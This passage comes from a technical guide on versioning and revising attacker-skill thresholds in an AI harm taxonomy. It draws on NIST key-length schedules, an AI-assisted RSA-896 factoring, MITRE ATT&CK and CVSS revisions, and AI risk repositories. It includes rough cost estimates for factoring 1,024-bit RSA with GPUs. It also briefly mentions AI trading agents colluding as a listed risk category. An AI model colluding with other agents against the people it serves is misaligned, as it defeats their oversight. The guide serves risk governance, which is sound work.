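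| 2,048 bits | 112 bits | Acceptable until the end of 2030 | Draft: deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| 3,072 bits | 128 bits | No end date | Draft: disallowed after 2035 |

The 2005 dates come from a NIST transition plan, and *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012) reproduces the later dates for 80 bits. *NIST's Roadmap* lists the draft dates, which NIST proposed in November 2024. In these tables, "deprecated" means users may continue use if they accept the risk.

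NIST lets the owner of a disallowed key use it to open existing files but not to encrypt new ones. Similarly, auditors can still consult an expired attacker threshold when they examine an old decision.

NIST also tells agencies to choose a strength that will last for as long as the data need protection. A file that must stay secret until 2040 needs a key that will still be strong enough then. A developer publishing an open-weight model faces the same problem, since people will use the model for years. The relevant threshold is the lowest one expected over that period, even if today's is higher.

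The end dates have not been firm. NIST gave 80-bit methods three more years. Its draft would give 2,048-bit RSA five more, because users will be moving to quantum-resistant methods at the time. Attackers had not become weaker in either case. The dates combine a judgement about attackers with one about how quickly users can change their systems. A harm taxonomy should keep the two judgements separate, so that a policy team that needs more time requests an exception instead of changing the expiry date.

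NIST's draft revision (Barker and Barker, 2025) separates the dates from the rest of the guidance by removing the time frames and referring readers to *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019). This resembles a stable entry with a dated layer. Besides setting end dates, NIST reviews its cryptography publications periodically.

#### The factoring of RSA-896

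In September 2026, researchers using AI agents twice broke the public record for factoring an RSA number. The previous record, RSA-250, had stood since February 2020. Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September, according to Gudipati (2026) in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. On 19 September, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor an 896-bit number and published its two prime factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

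Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), it ran on up to 2,048 GPUs between their regular jobs and didn't use a fundamentally faster method.

The standard estimate of the work needed to factor a number *N* this way is proportional to

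exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

*Is RSA broken?*, an unofficial monitoring site, estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, which agrees with this formula. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896 and would take 900 GPU-years, or a little over five months on 2,048 GPUs running continuously. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $16 million. The estimate is rough because it ignores memory and the difficulty of spreading the final stages over many machines.

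A 1,024-bit key is therefore probably out of reach for a hobbyist but not for a company with a large data centre, as Weis also concludes. Nobody has publicly factored a 1,024-bit RSA key yet. But because NIST had disallowed such keys for new protection more than 12 years earlier, an organisation that followed its schedule had no new keys to replace in September.

In a threshold record, this result would mainly affect the skill field, because Claude did programming that used to need a specialist. It doesn't show that a novice could do the same, since the person directing the work was a researcher at an AI company with access to its machines.

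Expiry periods are easier to set for key lengths than for most harms because cryptographers can calculate how the work of breaking a key grows with its length. Nobody has such a formula for voice fraud or a pandemic, so a harm taxonomy needs much shorter expiry periods than NIST's. NIST warns that its estimates assume currently known methods and that a new attack could make an algorithm completely insecure, so even a threshold with a formula needs an event trigger.

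### Events worth defining in advance

An event is useful as a trigger for revision only if two people can agree on whether it has happened, so the maintainer should write a test for each event in advance.

| Event | Example of a test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes a named evaluation | An outside tester reports that the model took over a named practice network unaided in at least half its runs | Whether attackers can get the same model, tools and token budget |
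| Someone releases that ability as open weights | A model that anyone can download reaches the same score under the same conditions | What it costs to run |
| A lower tier causes a confirmed incident | Investigators establish the attacker's skill and tools and find no skilled accomplice | How many similar attackers failed |
| The price falls sharply | The cost of one success on a fixed task has halved since the record's date | Whether money was the obstacle |

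The water-utility intrusion would fail the third test because the attacker's skill is uncertain. AISI's Zero Energy result would pass the first test. Once a model passes an evaluation, the maintainer has to name a harder one for the trigger to fire again.

The price test uses the cost of a success because the price per token can be misleading. A new model may cost less per token but use more tokens, or cost more per token but succeed far more often. If attempts in the earlier example fell from $400 to $100 each, a better than even chance of success would cost the novice $700 instead of $2,800. Under a policy that covers anyone who can spend $1,000, the threshold would have fallen even though the model was no better.

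### Combining the triggers

The three triggers work best together if a review is due on the earliest of the expiry date, a short deadline after a defined event, and the next calendar review. Suppose a cyber entry is due for its calendar review on 1 July and expires on 1 September. If a model passes the named evaluation on 10 April and the deadline after an event is 14 days, the maintainer has to review the entry by 24 April.

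A review may leave the value unchanged, but only new evidence should extend the expiry date. The taxonomy should also list which entries each review-triggering event affects. Otherwise, one strong cyber result could trigger a review of every entry, including those that depend on laboratory work.

The calendar review can then focus on problems that don't show up in a single entry, such as a scale that puts nearly everything in one tier. It is also the time to replace events that have already happened.

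### Signs that a taxonomy is ageing

Five measures are cheap enough to calculate every quarter. Their trends matter more than any universal limit.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cases filed under "other" | Divide them by all the cases filed that quarter | Cases that analysts forced into a neighbouring entry |
| Disagreement between raters | Have two people classify the same cases independently | Errors that both raters make |
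| Entries past expiry | Divide lapsed records by all records with an expiry date | Dates that someone extended without evidence |
| Median age of evidence | Count from when the researchers collected the data | A few very old records on grave harms |
| Lag from first incident to first entry | Count the days between them | Incidents that still have no entry |

The first measure isn't enough on its own, because ATT&CK's gap on orchestration produced no cases marked "other". The lag can also mislead, because an average over finished entries looks good if the hardest cases are still waiting. The maintainer should therefore also report the age of the oldest unresolved case. Reporting the lag from public disclosure separately helps too, because nobody can add an entry for an attack they don't know about.

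Raw agreement between raters can look healthy on a scale that has stopped separating cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 85% of cases. If they use four actor tiers equally often, the agreement expected by chance is 25%, and kappa is 0.80. If both put 90% of cases in "novice" and 10% in "expert team", the agreement expected by chance is 82%, and kappa is only 0.17, because their agreement mostly reflects how often they both choose "novice".

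METR's trend helps interpret the median age of evidence. On that trend, the time horizon grows almost sevenfold in ten months, so if the evidence for a cyber entry is ten months old, there is good reason to look for something newer.

### Back-testing on last year's incidents

A back-test shows how the taxonomy would have performed if nobody had changed it. The maintainer takes the version in force on 1 January of last year and collects the incidents that followed, preferably from a source that doesn't use the taxonomy's categories. Two raters then classify each incident with the old version, without seeing the later revisions, and record the attacker's tier if the evidence supports one.

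Suppose the maintainers collect 120 incidents, of which 18 fit no entry. Among the other 102, the attacker's skill is known in 60, and in nine of those it was below the recorded threshold. Some attackers below a threshold with a 50% cut-off will still succeed, so nine cases spread over nine entries may mean little. If seven of them fall under one entry, its threshold is probably too high.

The maintainer should then test the triggers against past events. Suppose an entry gave "state" as the threshold for AI-orchestrated intrusion on 1 January 2026. A half-yearly schedule would have prompted a review on 1 July. A capability rule based on The Last Ones, AISI's practice network, would have prompted one in April, when Claude Mythos Preview completed it. CISA's alert of 30 November would probably not have triggered an incident rule, because it named the attackers' tools but not their skill. The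 capability rule would have been the fastest of the three, but only if the maintainer would have chosen it in January, since anyone designing triggers after the fact is tempted to pick the ones that worked.

A back-test should also count false alarms. If 12 events start reviews and only three lead to a change, the effort spent on the other nine may be reasonable for pandemics but not for spam. For harms with no incidents, the maintainer can replay published test results in the same way, though this only checks how quickly the triggers respond to evidence, not whether the thresholds were right.

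### Revising at every headline, and only downwards

A news report can be a good reason to check a value, but it is a poor basis for changing one. Lu's post about RSA-260 went viral in September, and Hall examined in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* whether Lu had really used just "good old pencil and paper". *Is RSA broken?* attributes the result to a known method running on GPUs. A maintainer who took the pencil-and-paper joke literally might have recorded a mathematical breakthrough that threatened every RSA key. Cryptographers now have a panel of 21 specialists to separate real breaks from false alarms. For a small taxonomy, it can be enough to log reports and start a formal review only when a defined event occurs.

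Even a careful measurement can be too uncertain to justify revising a threshold. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the plausible range for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, but they used a new, harder set of tasks, so the figures are hard to compare. The March estimate was a good reason to review thresholds sooner, but it was too noisy to justify lowering them.

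Thresholds can also rise, because security improves. Software makers repair flaws, banks add checks, and developers of DNA screening programs learn to catch redesigned proteins. If the maintainer never raises a threshold in response, more and more entries end up at "novice", and the policy keeps requiring safeguards that may no longer be needed.

Raising a threshold should require stronger evidence than lowering it, because raising it by mistake leaves people unprotected. People from the lower tier should try the attack with current tools against the new defence, and their success rate should be clearly below the cut-off. The defence also has to cover nearly all the likely targets. If 90% of banks call customers back before moving money, a fraudster can look for customers of the other 10%, so the shared threshold for voice fraud stays the same.

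## Publishing a revision without breaking what depends on it

After a maintainer changes a threshold, other people's policies, test plans and incident records still use the old one. Some of these people won't hear about the change, and others will combine the new value with an old definition. Users of ATT&CK, CVSS and the AI risk repositories all face this problem, but the revisions differ. MITRE reorganises ATT&CK's categories, FIRST rebuilds the CVSS scale, and repository maintainers mostly add material.

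### Changing the categories: ATT&CK

In a 2022 survey that MITRE (2026) cites, more than 80% of North American organisations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security strategy. Many have built its identifiers into alerts, reports and dashboards, and each new release can make these outdated.

#### Separate version numbers

ATT&CK has several version numbers because its parts change at different speeds and different people control them. MITRE's *Versioning Philosophy*, a draft guide for programmers, argues that one number could not cover them all.

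| What the number covers | Example | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole catalogue | 19.1 | The first part rises with each spring and autumn release, the second with small corrections |
| One object, such as a technique | 1.3 | MITRE changes the object's content |
| ATT&CK's data format | 3.3.0 | MITRE changes the fields or the rules for filling them in |
| STIX, the exchange format underneath | 2.1 | OASIS revises it |

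The data format changes much less often than the content. MITRE's *Archived Changelog* lists no format changes for versions 15, 16 and 17 of the catalogue, so a program that could read version 15 could also read the other two. If a single version number had covered both format and content, programmers would have had to check each release for format changes.

A major change in an object's own version number (1.0 to 2.0) marks a revision that affects how analysts interpret the entry, while a minor one (1.2 to 1.3) marks a revision that generally leaves their earlier conclusions intact. This is a good test for attacker thresholds too, because it depends on whether readers' conclusions change rather than on how much text the maintainer rewrote.

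The catalogue's version number is less helpful because every spring and autumn release counts as major. Users could not tell from the number 19 how much work that release would cause them.

#### Retiring an entry

MITRE sorts the changes in each release into types. These are the main ones:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major change | The object's version goes up by a whole number | *File Access*, 2.0 to 3.0 |
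| Minor change | The version goes up by a tenth | *Command Execution*, 2.0 to 2.1 |
| Patch | MITRE fixes a typo, link or similar detail and keeps the version | *Service Metadata*, still 2.0 |
| Revocation | Another object replaces this one | *System Firmware*, replaced by *Modify Firmware: System Firmware* |
| Deprecation | MITRE stops using the object and doesn't replace it | *Data Sources*, in version 18 |
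| Deletion | The object is no longer in the data | – |

A harm taxonomy should avoid deleting entries, because a user who looks up a deleted entry finds nothing and can't tell whether its identifier was ever valid. If MITRE has revoked an entry, the user can follow a link to its successor. A deprecated entry at least shows that MITRE has stopped using it.

MITRE sometimes restores deprecated entries. In version 20, it restored the mobile technique *Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means*, which was last included in version 11 and had been out of the catalogue for almost four years. The technique covers attackers who get a malicious app onto a phone without going through an official app store, according to Glexia's *T1476*, a copy of the entry on a security company's site. In version 18, MITRE had restored another mobile technique, *Abuse Accessibility Features*, last included in version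 6, more than five years earlier.

Attackers could have used both techniques throughout. But an analyst who charts cases by technique may see several years with no cases of app delivery by other means, because the catalogue had no current entry for them in those years. A maintainer who restores an entry should publish the dates of the gap with it. Restoring an entry is much easier if the old record and identifier still exist.

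#### Changelogs for people and for programs

MITRE publishes two detailed lists of changes with each ATT&CK release. One is for human readers and shows an entry's old and new text side by side. The other is a machine-readable JSON file, which a security team can automatically compare with the identifiers in its own rules.

Organisations often skip releases and then need to know the combined effect of several changelogs. ATT&CK Sync, a free tool from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists the changes between any two versions a user picks, according to the centre's *Get in Sync with ATT&CK* (2025). The centre's *Published Projects* page explains that the tool is needed because most projects that use ATT&CK depend on the release that was current when they were built, and quickly fall behind.

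#### The split of Defense Evasion

The largest recent test of this system was the split of Defense Evasion in version 19. A copy of the old definition on CISA's website covers both attackers who hide their activity and attackers who uninstall or disable security software. Defenders need to respond to the two differently. If an attacker is hiding, the security tools still work and an analyst has to search their data more carefully, but data from a tool the attacker has switched off can't be trusted.

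MITRE therefore created two tactics. Stealth, as MITRE defines it, covers concealment "without modifying security controls", while Defense Impairment covers direct interference with those controls. MITRE gave Defense Impairment a new identifier, TA0112, and reused Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005, for Stealth.

MITRE explained the reasons in a blog post in March 2026, a month or so before the release. It also published a crosswalk, a table that maps the old entries to the new ones, as a JSON file and as a spreadsheet file. The spreadsheet version labels each change, for example as "Revoked" or "Merged into new technique", according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), a guide by a company that sells security software. Users can filter it by these labels, which matters because some changes take far more work than others:

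| Change | Example | Can a program convert old records? |
|---|---|---|
| Same technique, new tactic | *Masquerading* (T1036) moves to Stealth | Yes |
| New identifier | The firewall technique T1562.004 becomes T1686 | Mostly; Windows cases now have an identifier of their own |
| Merger | T1562, T1562.001 and T1562.006 become T1685 | Yes, but not back again |
| Split | T1211 now covers only exploitation for hiding; the new T1687 covers exploitation for breaking defences | No, someone has to read each record |

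Most technique identifiers stayed the same in MITRE ATT&CK v19. Elastic, which makes security software, updated its own rules and flagged the outdated ones that customers had written. For each flagged rule that still pointed to the old tactic, Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* tells the customer to decide whether the behaviour involves avoiding detection or disabling a control. Customers can't use a crosswalk to decide this, because the old category didn't distinguish between the two.

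#### An identifier that changes meaning

Reusing TA0005 causes a less visible problem. Each alert in Elastic's system keeps a copy of the tactic it had when it was created, so a search for TA0005 returns old alerts where the ID means Defense Evasion and new ones where it means Stealth.

Suppose a company gets 100 Defense Evasion alerts a month, 60 for hiding and 40 for disabling tools. After the change, its TA0005 chart drops to 60. A manager might conclude that attacks had fallen by 40%, although the attackers had changed nothing. Elastic advises customers who want both kinds of alert to search for TA0005 and TA0112 together. This search still doesn't reproduce the old category exactly, because a few techniques moved to other tactics, such as Execution and Lateral Movement.

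Searching by name can also mislead, because the catalogue's separate section for mobile devices still has a tactic called Defense Evasion, which MITRE lists as TA0030. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, already uses the new definition of TA0005, *Stealth*, so someone who compares it with CISA's copy finds two incompatible definitions under one identifier.

There is a reasonable case for MITRE's decision to keep TA0005. Detection rules that refer to it kept working on release day, and many of them concerned behaviour that now belongs to Stealth. Two new identifiers would have broken all those rules at once. But teams usually notice and repair broken rules, whereas they can miss for years that a rule matches less than it used to. D3 Security warns that teams that don't add TA0112 will have a new blind spot.

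For a harm taxonomy, this trade-off favours new identifiers. Its users are mostly people who write policies and audit decisions. A broken reference takes them an afternoon to fix, but an auditor could misjudge a release decision if a reference changed meaning without notice.

#### Tools that lag behind

Users can adopt a revision only when their software supports it. In *Cortex XDR MITRE ATT&CK v16* (2026), a post on Palo Alto Networks' customer forum, a customer complained that the company's detection product still seemed to offer ATT&CK version 16, from October 2024, after version 19 had come out. Support staff had told the customer months earlier that version 17 was planned.

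Meanwhile, Palo Alto's own threat researchers were publishing reports with version 19 identifiers. The customer could either misfile such activity under the old "Evasion" category or leave the field blank. This is one person's account, and Palo Alto may have had plans the customer didn't know about. Elastic's rule editor has the opposite restriction and accepts only version 19, so a company that uses both products would need the crosswalk even to compare its own records.

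The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Best Defense Is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK* (2024) warns that "a version 8 defense may not protect against a version 12 adversary". That is true when a release adds techniques that attackers have started to use, but not when it only reorganises existing ones. As D3 Security points out, no attacker changed their behaviour on the day of the split. Maintainers should tell users whether a release covers new threats or only changes labels, because delaying the update leaves users exposed in the first case and mainly spoils their statistics in the second.

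Reorganising a taxonomy can distort statistics considerably. In July 2020 MITRE introduced sub-techniques and reduced the number of techniques for business networks from 266 to 156, with 272 sub-techniques below them. Anyone who measured an attacker's skill by counting techniques would have seen a sudden drop. MITRE handled the change carefully by publishing a test version in March, separately listing the changes between the test and final releases, and keeping the old catalogue online.

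### Changing the scale: CVSS

When a maintainer changes a scale, every old value becomes doubtful, even in entries nobody has edited. The history of CVSS shows why users need to know which version produced a score.

| Version | Released | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | June 2015 | Added Scope (whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component) and user interaction; rated the access rights an attacker needs instead of the number of logins; replaced partial and complete impact with low and high |
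| 3.1 | June 2019 | Clarified definitions and corrected formulas, with no new metrics |
| 4.0 | November 2023 | Replaced Scope with separate ratings for other systems; separated running conditions from attack complexity; replaced the formula with a table of ranked sets |

#### Why each score string names its version

A CVSS version 2 vector does not include its version number. Heartbleed's is `AV:N/AC:L/Au:N/C:P/I:N/A:N`, so readers have to recognise the version from the abbreviations. Since version 3.0, every vector has begun with its version, as in `CVSS:3.1`.

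This label became essential with the move from 3.0 to 3.1. Some definitions and formulas changed, as FIRST (2019) explains in its user guide, but the rest of the string stayed the same, so only the label shows which version's rules an analyst used.

One of the corrections fixed a fault in the environmental score that gave certain vulnerabilities a lower score for a worse value. In FIRST's example, raising the impact on confidentiality from low to high reduced the score from 5.6 to 5.5. This happened because the formula subtracts a term that grew faster than the rest of the formula at the top of the range. FIRST compared several repairs and chose one that altered few other scores.

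FIRST then reported the size of the effect. Fewer than 7% of the possible combinations had an environmental score 0.1 higher, fewer than 1% had one 0.1 lower, and none changed by more than 0.1. This is a good model for a harm taxonomy because users could decide from those figures whether they needed to recalculate anything.

The clarified definitions could change a score much more than the corrected formulas. Under version 3.0, analysts could take certain system settings into account when they rated attack complexity. Under version 3.1, they must assume that the system already has whatever reasonable settings the attack needs. If a flaw gives a remote attacker full control only when an optional feature is switched on, an analyst could have rated its complexity "high" under 3.0, for a score of 8.1. Under 3.1, the complexity is "low" and the score is 9.8.

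Version 3.1 also made explicit that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target. This didn't change any formula either, but an analyst who had assumed a less knowledgeable attacker would now have to rate some flaws differently. A harm taxonomy should therefore treat a new explanation of "novice" as a change to the scale if it could alter even one rating.

#### One flaw under two versions

In 2024 researchers disclosed regreSSHion (CVE-2024-6387), a flaw in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The flaw may let an attacker without an account take full control of a server, but the attacker has to win a race condition, meaning that two operations must happen in just the wrong order. *CVSS v4.0*, a guide by the software-security company Checkmarx, lists the flaw's score as 8.1 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.2 under CVSS 4.0.

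For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, version 3.1 adds an impact score and an exploitability score and rounds the total up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

*C*, *I* and *A* are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. All three are high here and count as 0.56 each, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The other letters stand for the attacker's position, attack complexity, access rights and user interaction. The attacker can attack over the network, needs no account and needs no help from a user, and each of these counts as 0.85. The race makes the complexity high, which counts as 0.44. Exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22. Impact and exploitability add up to 8.09, which rounds up to 8.1.

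Version 4.0 treats the race as a running condition, and Checkmarx rates the attack complexity as low. The same flaw therefore has `AC:H` in one vector and `AC:L` in the other. In FIRST's table, it falls into set 010200, which has a score of 9.2.

Comparing it with two other flaws shows why no simple conversion works:

| Flaw | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH flaw | 8.1 (high) | 9.2 (critical) | +1.1 |
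| Same flaw without the race | 9.8 (critical) | 9.3 (critical) | −0.5 |
| Heartbleed | 7.5 (high) | 8.7 (high) | +1.2 |

The need to win a race lowers the score by 1.7 points under version 3.1 but by only 0.1 under version 4.0, so adding a fixed amount to every old score would make some of them less accurate. Checkmarx attributes the OpenSSH flaw's higher score to better granularity and says version 4.0 prevents an excess of critical ratings. But this flaw's score rose, and version 4.0 scores it almost the same as one that an attacker can exploit every time.

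#### A policy with a number in it

The payment-card industry adopted CVSS version 2.0 as part of its security standard in 2007. According to FIRST, to comply, merchants had to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher.

Suppose a flaw lets a remote attacker read a password from a small piece of a server's memory, but only by exploiting a race condition with very narrow timing. Version 2 rates the complexity as high and the loss of confidentiality as partial, which gives a score of 2.6. Version 3.1 rates the loss as high because the password is so valuable, and the score is 5.9. With a limit of 4.0, the same merchant would pass under version 2 and fail under version 3.1. A policy that sets a limit such as "4.0" or "trained individual" therefore needs to name the version of the scale beside it.

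#### How the National Vulnerability Database managed the overlap

The US National Vulnerability Database began publishing CVSS version 3 scores in December 2015 and kept giving new flaws version 2 scores until July 2022. It left the existing version 2 scores in the database, so Heartbleed's record has both its original version 2 score of 5.0 and its later version 3 score of 7.5.

The long overlap gave users time to change their software and let researchers compare the two scales on the same flaws. It also meant double work for the database's analysts, and two organisations could both cite the database correctly but report different severities for the same flaw.

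The database did not re-score its whole archive when version 3 came out, so many older flaws had only a version 2 score for years. Version 2 vectors lack some of the information that version 3 needs, such as whether another person has to take part in the attack, so a program couldn't convert them and someone would have had to reread each description.

FIRST requires anyone who publishes CVSS data to include both the score and the vector, so anyone re-scoring an old flaw can at least start from the original judgements.

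### Changing the contents: AI risk repositories

AI risk repositories grow mainly by adding other people's lists. The MIT AI Risk Repository started in August 2024 with 777 risks, and its fourth version, in December 2025, has more than 1,700. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the approximate growth with each version:

| Version | Date | Months since the last version | Frameworks added | Risks added |
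|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | – | 43 | About 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 4 | 13 | About 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 4 | 9 | About 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 8 | 9 | About 200 |

The team describes these updates as regular, but the last interval was twice as long as the others, and the announcement gives no date for the next version. An auditor who relies on the repository therefore can't tell whether that version is late.

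The frameworks add up to 74, as Slattery and colleagues report. However, the December announcement also describes the repository as containing 65 frameworks and over 1,600 risks. Those figures fit version 3, so the standard description at the foot of the page was probably never updated. The rounded additions come to about 1,870 risks, while Slattery and colleagues count 1,725. Rounding may account for part of the difference, and the team may also have merged or removed some risks. Readers can't tell from a list of additions alone, so a changelog should include removals too.

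Version 3 also added a subdomain for multi-agent risks, raising the number of subdomains from 23 to 24. These risks arise when several AI systems interact, for example if trading agents built by different companies start to collude. The team had already classified more than a thousand risks without that option. Unless somebody rechecks them, a count of multi-agent risks will be too low, and it will seem to grow quickly as the team adds new frameworks. A maintainer who adds a category should state whether the older entries have been checked against it.

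#### Why more frameworks don't update a threshold

A new version of a repository can contain old evidence. Of the nine frameworks in the December 2025 update, four date from 2025, four from 2024 and one from 2023. The oldest, a British government paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, is a reasonable source for a list of risks, but whatever it implies about attackers reflects the models of 2023.

Repeated claims can also look like independent confirmation. Suppose five frameworks rate an attack as possible only for expert teams, all based on the same study of 2022 models. The repository would then have five matching entries that rest on one outdated piece of evidence. If a sixth framework rated the attack as now possible for novices, a majority vote would still favour the old rating.

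Some of the added frameworks could lead a maintainer to useful evidence. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, one analyses 499 reported incidents involving generative AI and another 135 involving chatbots. The maintainer would have to go back to those incidents to find out who the attackers were and what tools they had.

#### Maturity labels and parallel taxonomies

MITRE ATLAS, which is modelled on ATT&CK, catalogues attacks on AI systems and lets users filter techniques by maturity. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a realistic test, such as a mock attack, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real incident. Users can separate techniques shown only in research from those used in real attacks without a new set of categories.

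The labels measure how far a technique has spread, much as Exploit Maturity does in CVSS, and don't rate the skill it requires. A state agency may be the only attacker that has used a "realized" technique, and a student might be able to carry out a "feasible" one. The labels also can't show that an attack has become harder, because a technique that attackers used in 2024 stays "realized" after developers fix the weakness. A change from "demonstrated" to "realized" is still a useful trigger for reviewing a threshold.

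The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, instead keeps several taxonomies side by side. They include two versions from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one that classifies technical failures, and the MIT repository's categories. Each classification belongs to a named taxonomy, so analysts can apply a new taxonomy without erasing classifications made under an older one.

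This preserves the history well but makes counting difficult. Volunteers and research teams have classified different sets of incidents under each taxonomy, so a category with few cases may be rare or may just belong to a taxonomy that few people have applied. The same approach can work for a threshold layer for short periods, while an old and a new scale overlap, but over longer periods somebody has to choose which scale the policy follows.

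### Rules for a threshold layer

#### Which changes count as major

A change is major, however short the edit, if someone who relied on the old version could now reach a different decision. Replacing "expert team" with "novice" is therefore a major change, while adding three pages of evidence might be a minor one if it doesn't affect any policy.

The layer needs three version numbers, one for the taxonomy's entries, one for the scale and one for each threshold record. If the maintainer also distributes the data as a file, the file format needs a fourth.

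| Change | Version number | What users need |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a typo or a dead link | None | A line in the changelog |
| Adding evidence that supports the same value | Record, minor | A line in the changelog and the new expiry date |
| Changing the tier, the budget or the chance of success | Record, major | An alert |
| Redefining a tier or the cut-off for all entries | Scale, major | Advance notice, and new ratings for every affected record |
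| Splitting, merging or retiring an entry | Taxonomy, major | Advance notice and a crosswalk |
| Adding an entry | Taxonomy, minor | A statement of whether anyone has checked older cases against it |

Some changes are hard to classify as major or minor. If the maintainer's confidence in a value rises from 70% to 90%, most policies are unaffected, but a policy that applies only to values with at least 80% confidence would now take effect. When in doubt, the maintainer should treat a change as major, but not so often that users start to ignore the alerts. Adding an entry can also be a major change if cases move to it from an existing one.

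#### What the maintainer never overwrites

An identifier's meaning never changes. When the maintainer splits an entry, they revoke it and create two new identifiers, even if one of the new entries is nearly the same as the old one. If any case filed under an entry's old definition would not belong under the new one, the entry needs a new identifier.

The maintainer also leaves every published value in place, even a mistaken one, with its date, scale version and supporting evidence. If someone typed "novice" instead of "expert team", the maintainer adds the correction as a new record and keeps the wrong one visible, with a note that it was an error and the dates it was public. A developer may have made a decision based on it in the meantime.

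The exception is information that would help an attacker, such as a note in a biological entry that names the step novices find hardest. The maintainer may need to remove that text from the public version, including the archive, and replace it with a short notice giving the date and the general reason.

Keeping every record makes the layer longer and harder to read. Showing only the current record by default, with a link to the earlier ones, mostly solves this.

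#### Re-rating old cases

Old incidents need new ratings only when the scale or the categories change, not when a threshold falls. If experts carried out an attack in 2024 and the threshold fell to "novice" in 2026, the 2024 incident's "expert" rating is still correct.

When a re-rating is necessary, the maintainer records the new rating beside the old one. Suppose a taxonomy has 400 recorded cases, and a revision merges two entries and splits a third. A program can use the crosswalk to convert the 310 cases in the merged and unchanged entries. Two raters independently read the 90 cases from the split entry and agree on 78. The reports for the other 12 don't contain enough detail to decide, so those cases keep their old label and get an "unresolved" mark. The maintainer publishes the unresolved share, 3% of all cases.

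If the 12 were forced into whichever new entry seems likelier, the statistics would look tidier, but nobody could later tell those guesses from real classifications. Charts that cover dates before and after the revision should either use the combined categories throughout or show a break at the revision date.

Reading 90 cases is manageable, but reading 9,000 is not. Maintainers of a large database can re-rate a random sample and use it to estimate how the totals would change. They should still individually re-rate any case that a current policy cites as a reason for a safeguard.

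The new ratings are for statistics and for future decisions. Auditors still judge a past release by the threshold and scale of its time.

#### Telling dependent policies

The layer needs a register of the policies, test plans and databases that depend on it, so that the maintainer knows whom to notify of a revision. For each one, the register lists a contact, the entries it uses and the versions it follows. When a record changes, a program can match its identifier against the register and alert only the contacts affected. Owners of secret or commercial policies may not want to register, and they will have to rely on the machine-readable changelog.

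A policy can follow a taxonomy in two ways. It can name a fixed version, which keeps it stable but lets it fall behind, as the forum customer's detection software had. Or it can always follow the latest version, in which case its requirements may change without any decision by its owner. For attacker thresholds, a mixture of the two is safer:

> This policy uses version 5 of the taxonomy and version 2 of its scale. If the maintainer lowers a threshold, the lower value applies at once. Any other change applies only after this policy's owner adopts it.

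Under this clause, a reorganisation can't disrupt the policy unexpectedly, and no one has to wait for a committee before acting on evidence of a new danger. The clause also fits the rule that a developer may tighten a threshold during an assessment but not loosen it.

The clause gives the maintainer a lot of power, since a mistaken revision could immediately oblige several companies to add safeguards or delay a model. Owners may reasonably accept automatic changes only for catastrophic harms and ask for a few days' notice on everything else. They can also ask for a say in how the taxonomy develops. ATT&CK has had an advisory council since February 2026, with members from CISA and from companies such as Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase. MITRE considers the council's recommendations but makes the final decision. The maintainer of a threshold layer needs to keep the final decision too, because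 the companies that depend on a threshold may also benefit if it stays high.

For a new scale or a reorganisation, the maintainer should publish a trial version with its crosswalk, leave time for comments and announce the date when support for the old version will end. One review cycle of overlap between the versions is probably enough, and six and a half years would be far too long when AI models change every few months. During the overlap, the maintainer publishes each threshold on both scales, and the register shows which policies still use the old one.

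## One revision worked from start to finish

The entry in this example is "intrusion into several government networks and bulk theft of records". It covers an attacker who gets into the networks of at least three government bodies in one campaign and copies at least a million personal records. The taxonomy and its maintainer are invented, but the breach behind the revision is real.

The taxonomy has four actor tiers: novice, trained individual, expert team and state. A trained individual understands networks and common security tools but could not carry out this attack without a model. An expert team has at least one member who could, and it may consist of only that person, because the taxonomy records team size in a separate field.

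### The record in early 2025

Every value in this record is an illustrative judgement of the kind a careful maintainer might have made at the time.

| Field | Record 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Entry | GOV-07, intrusion into several government networks and bulk theft of records |
| Actor tier | Expert team (best estimate and precautionary value) |
| Team size | 5–10 people |
| Time | 3–6 months, including preparation |
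| Money | $50,000–$200,000, mostly for the team's working time |
| Compute | Ordinary computers and rented servers |
| Chance of success | At least 20% per campaign |
| Model assumed | Chat assistants of early 2025, used for advice |
| As of | 1 March 2025 |
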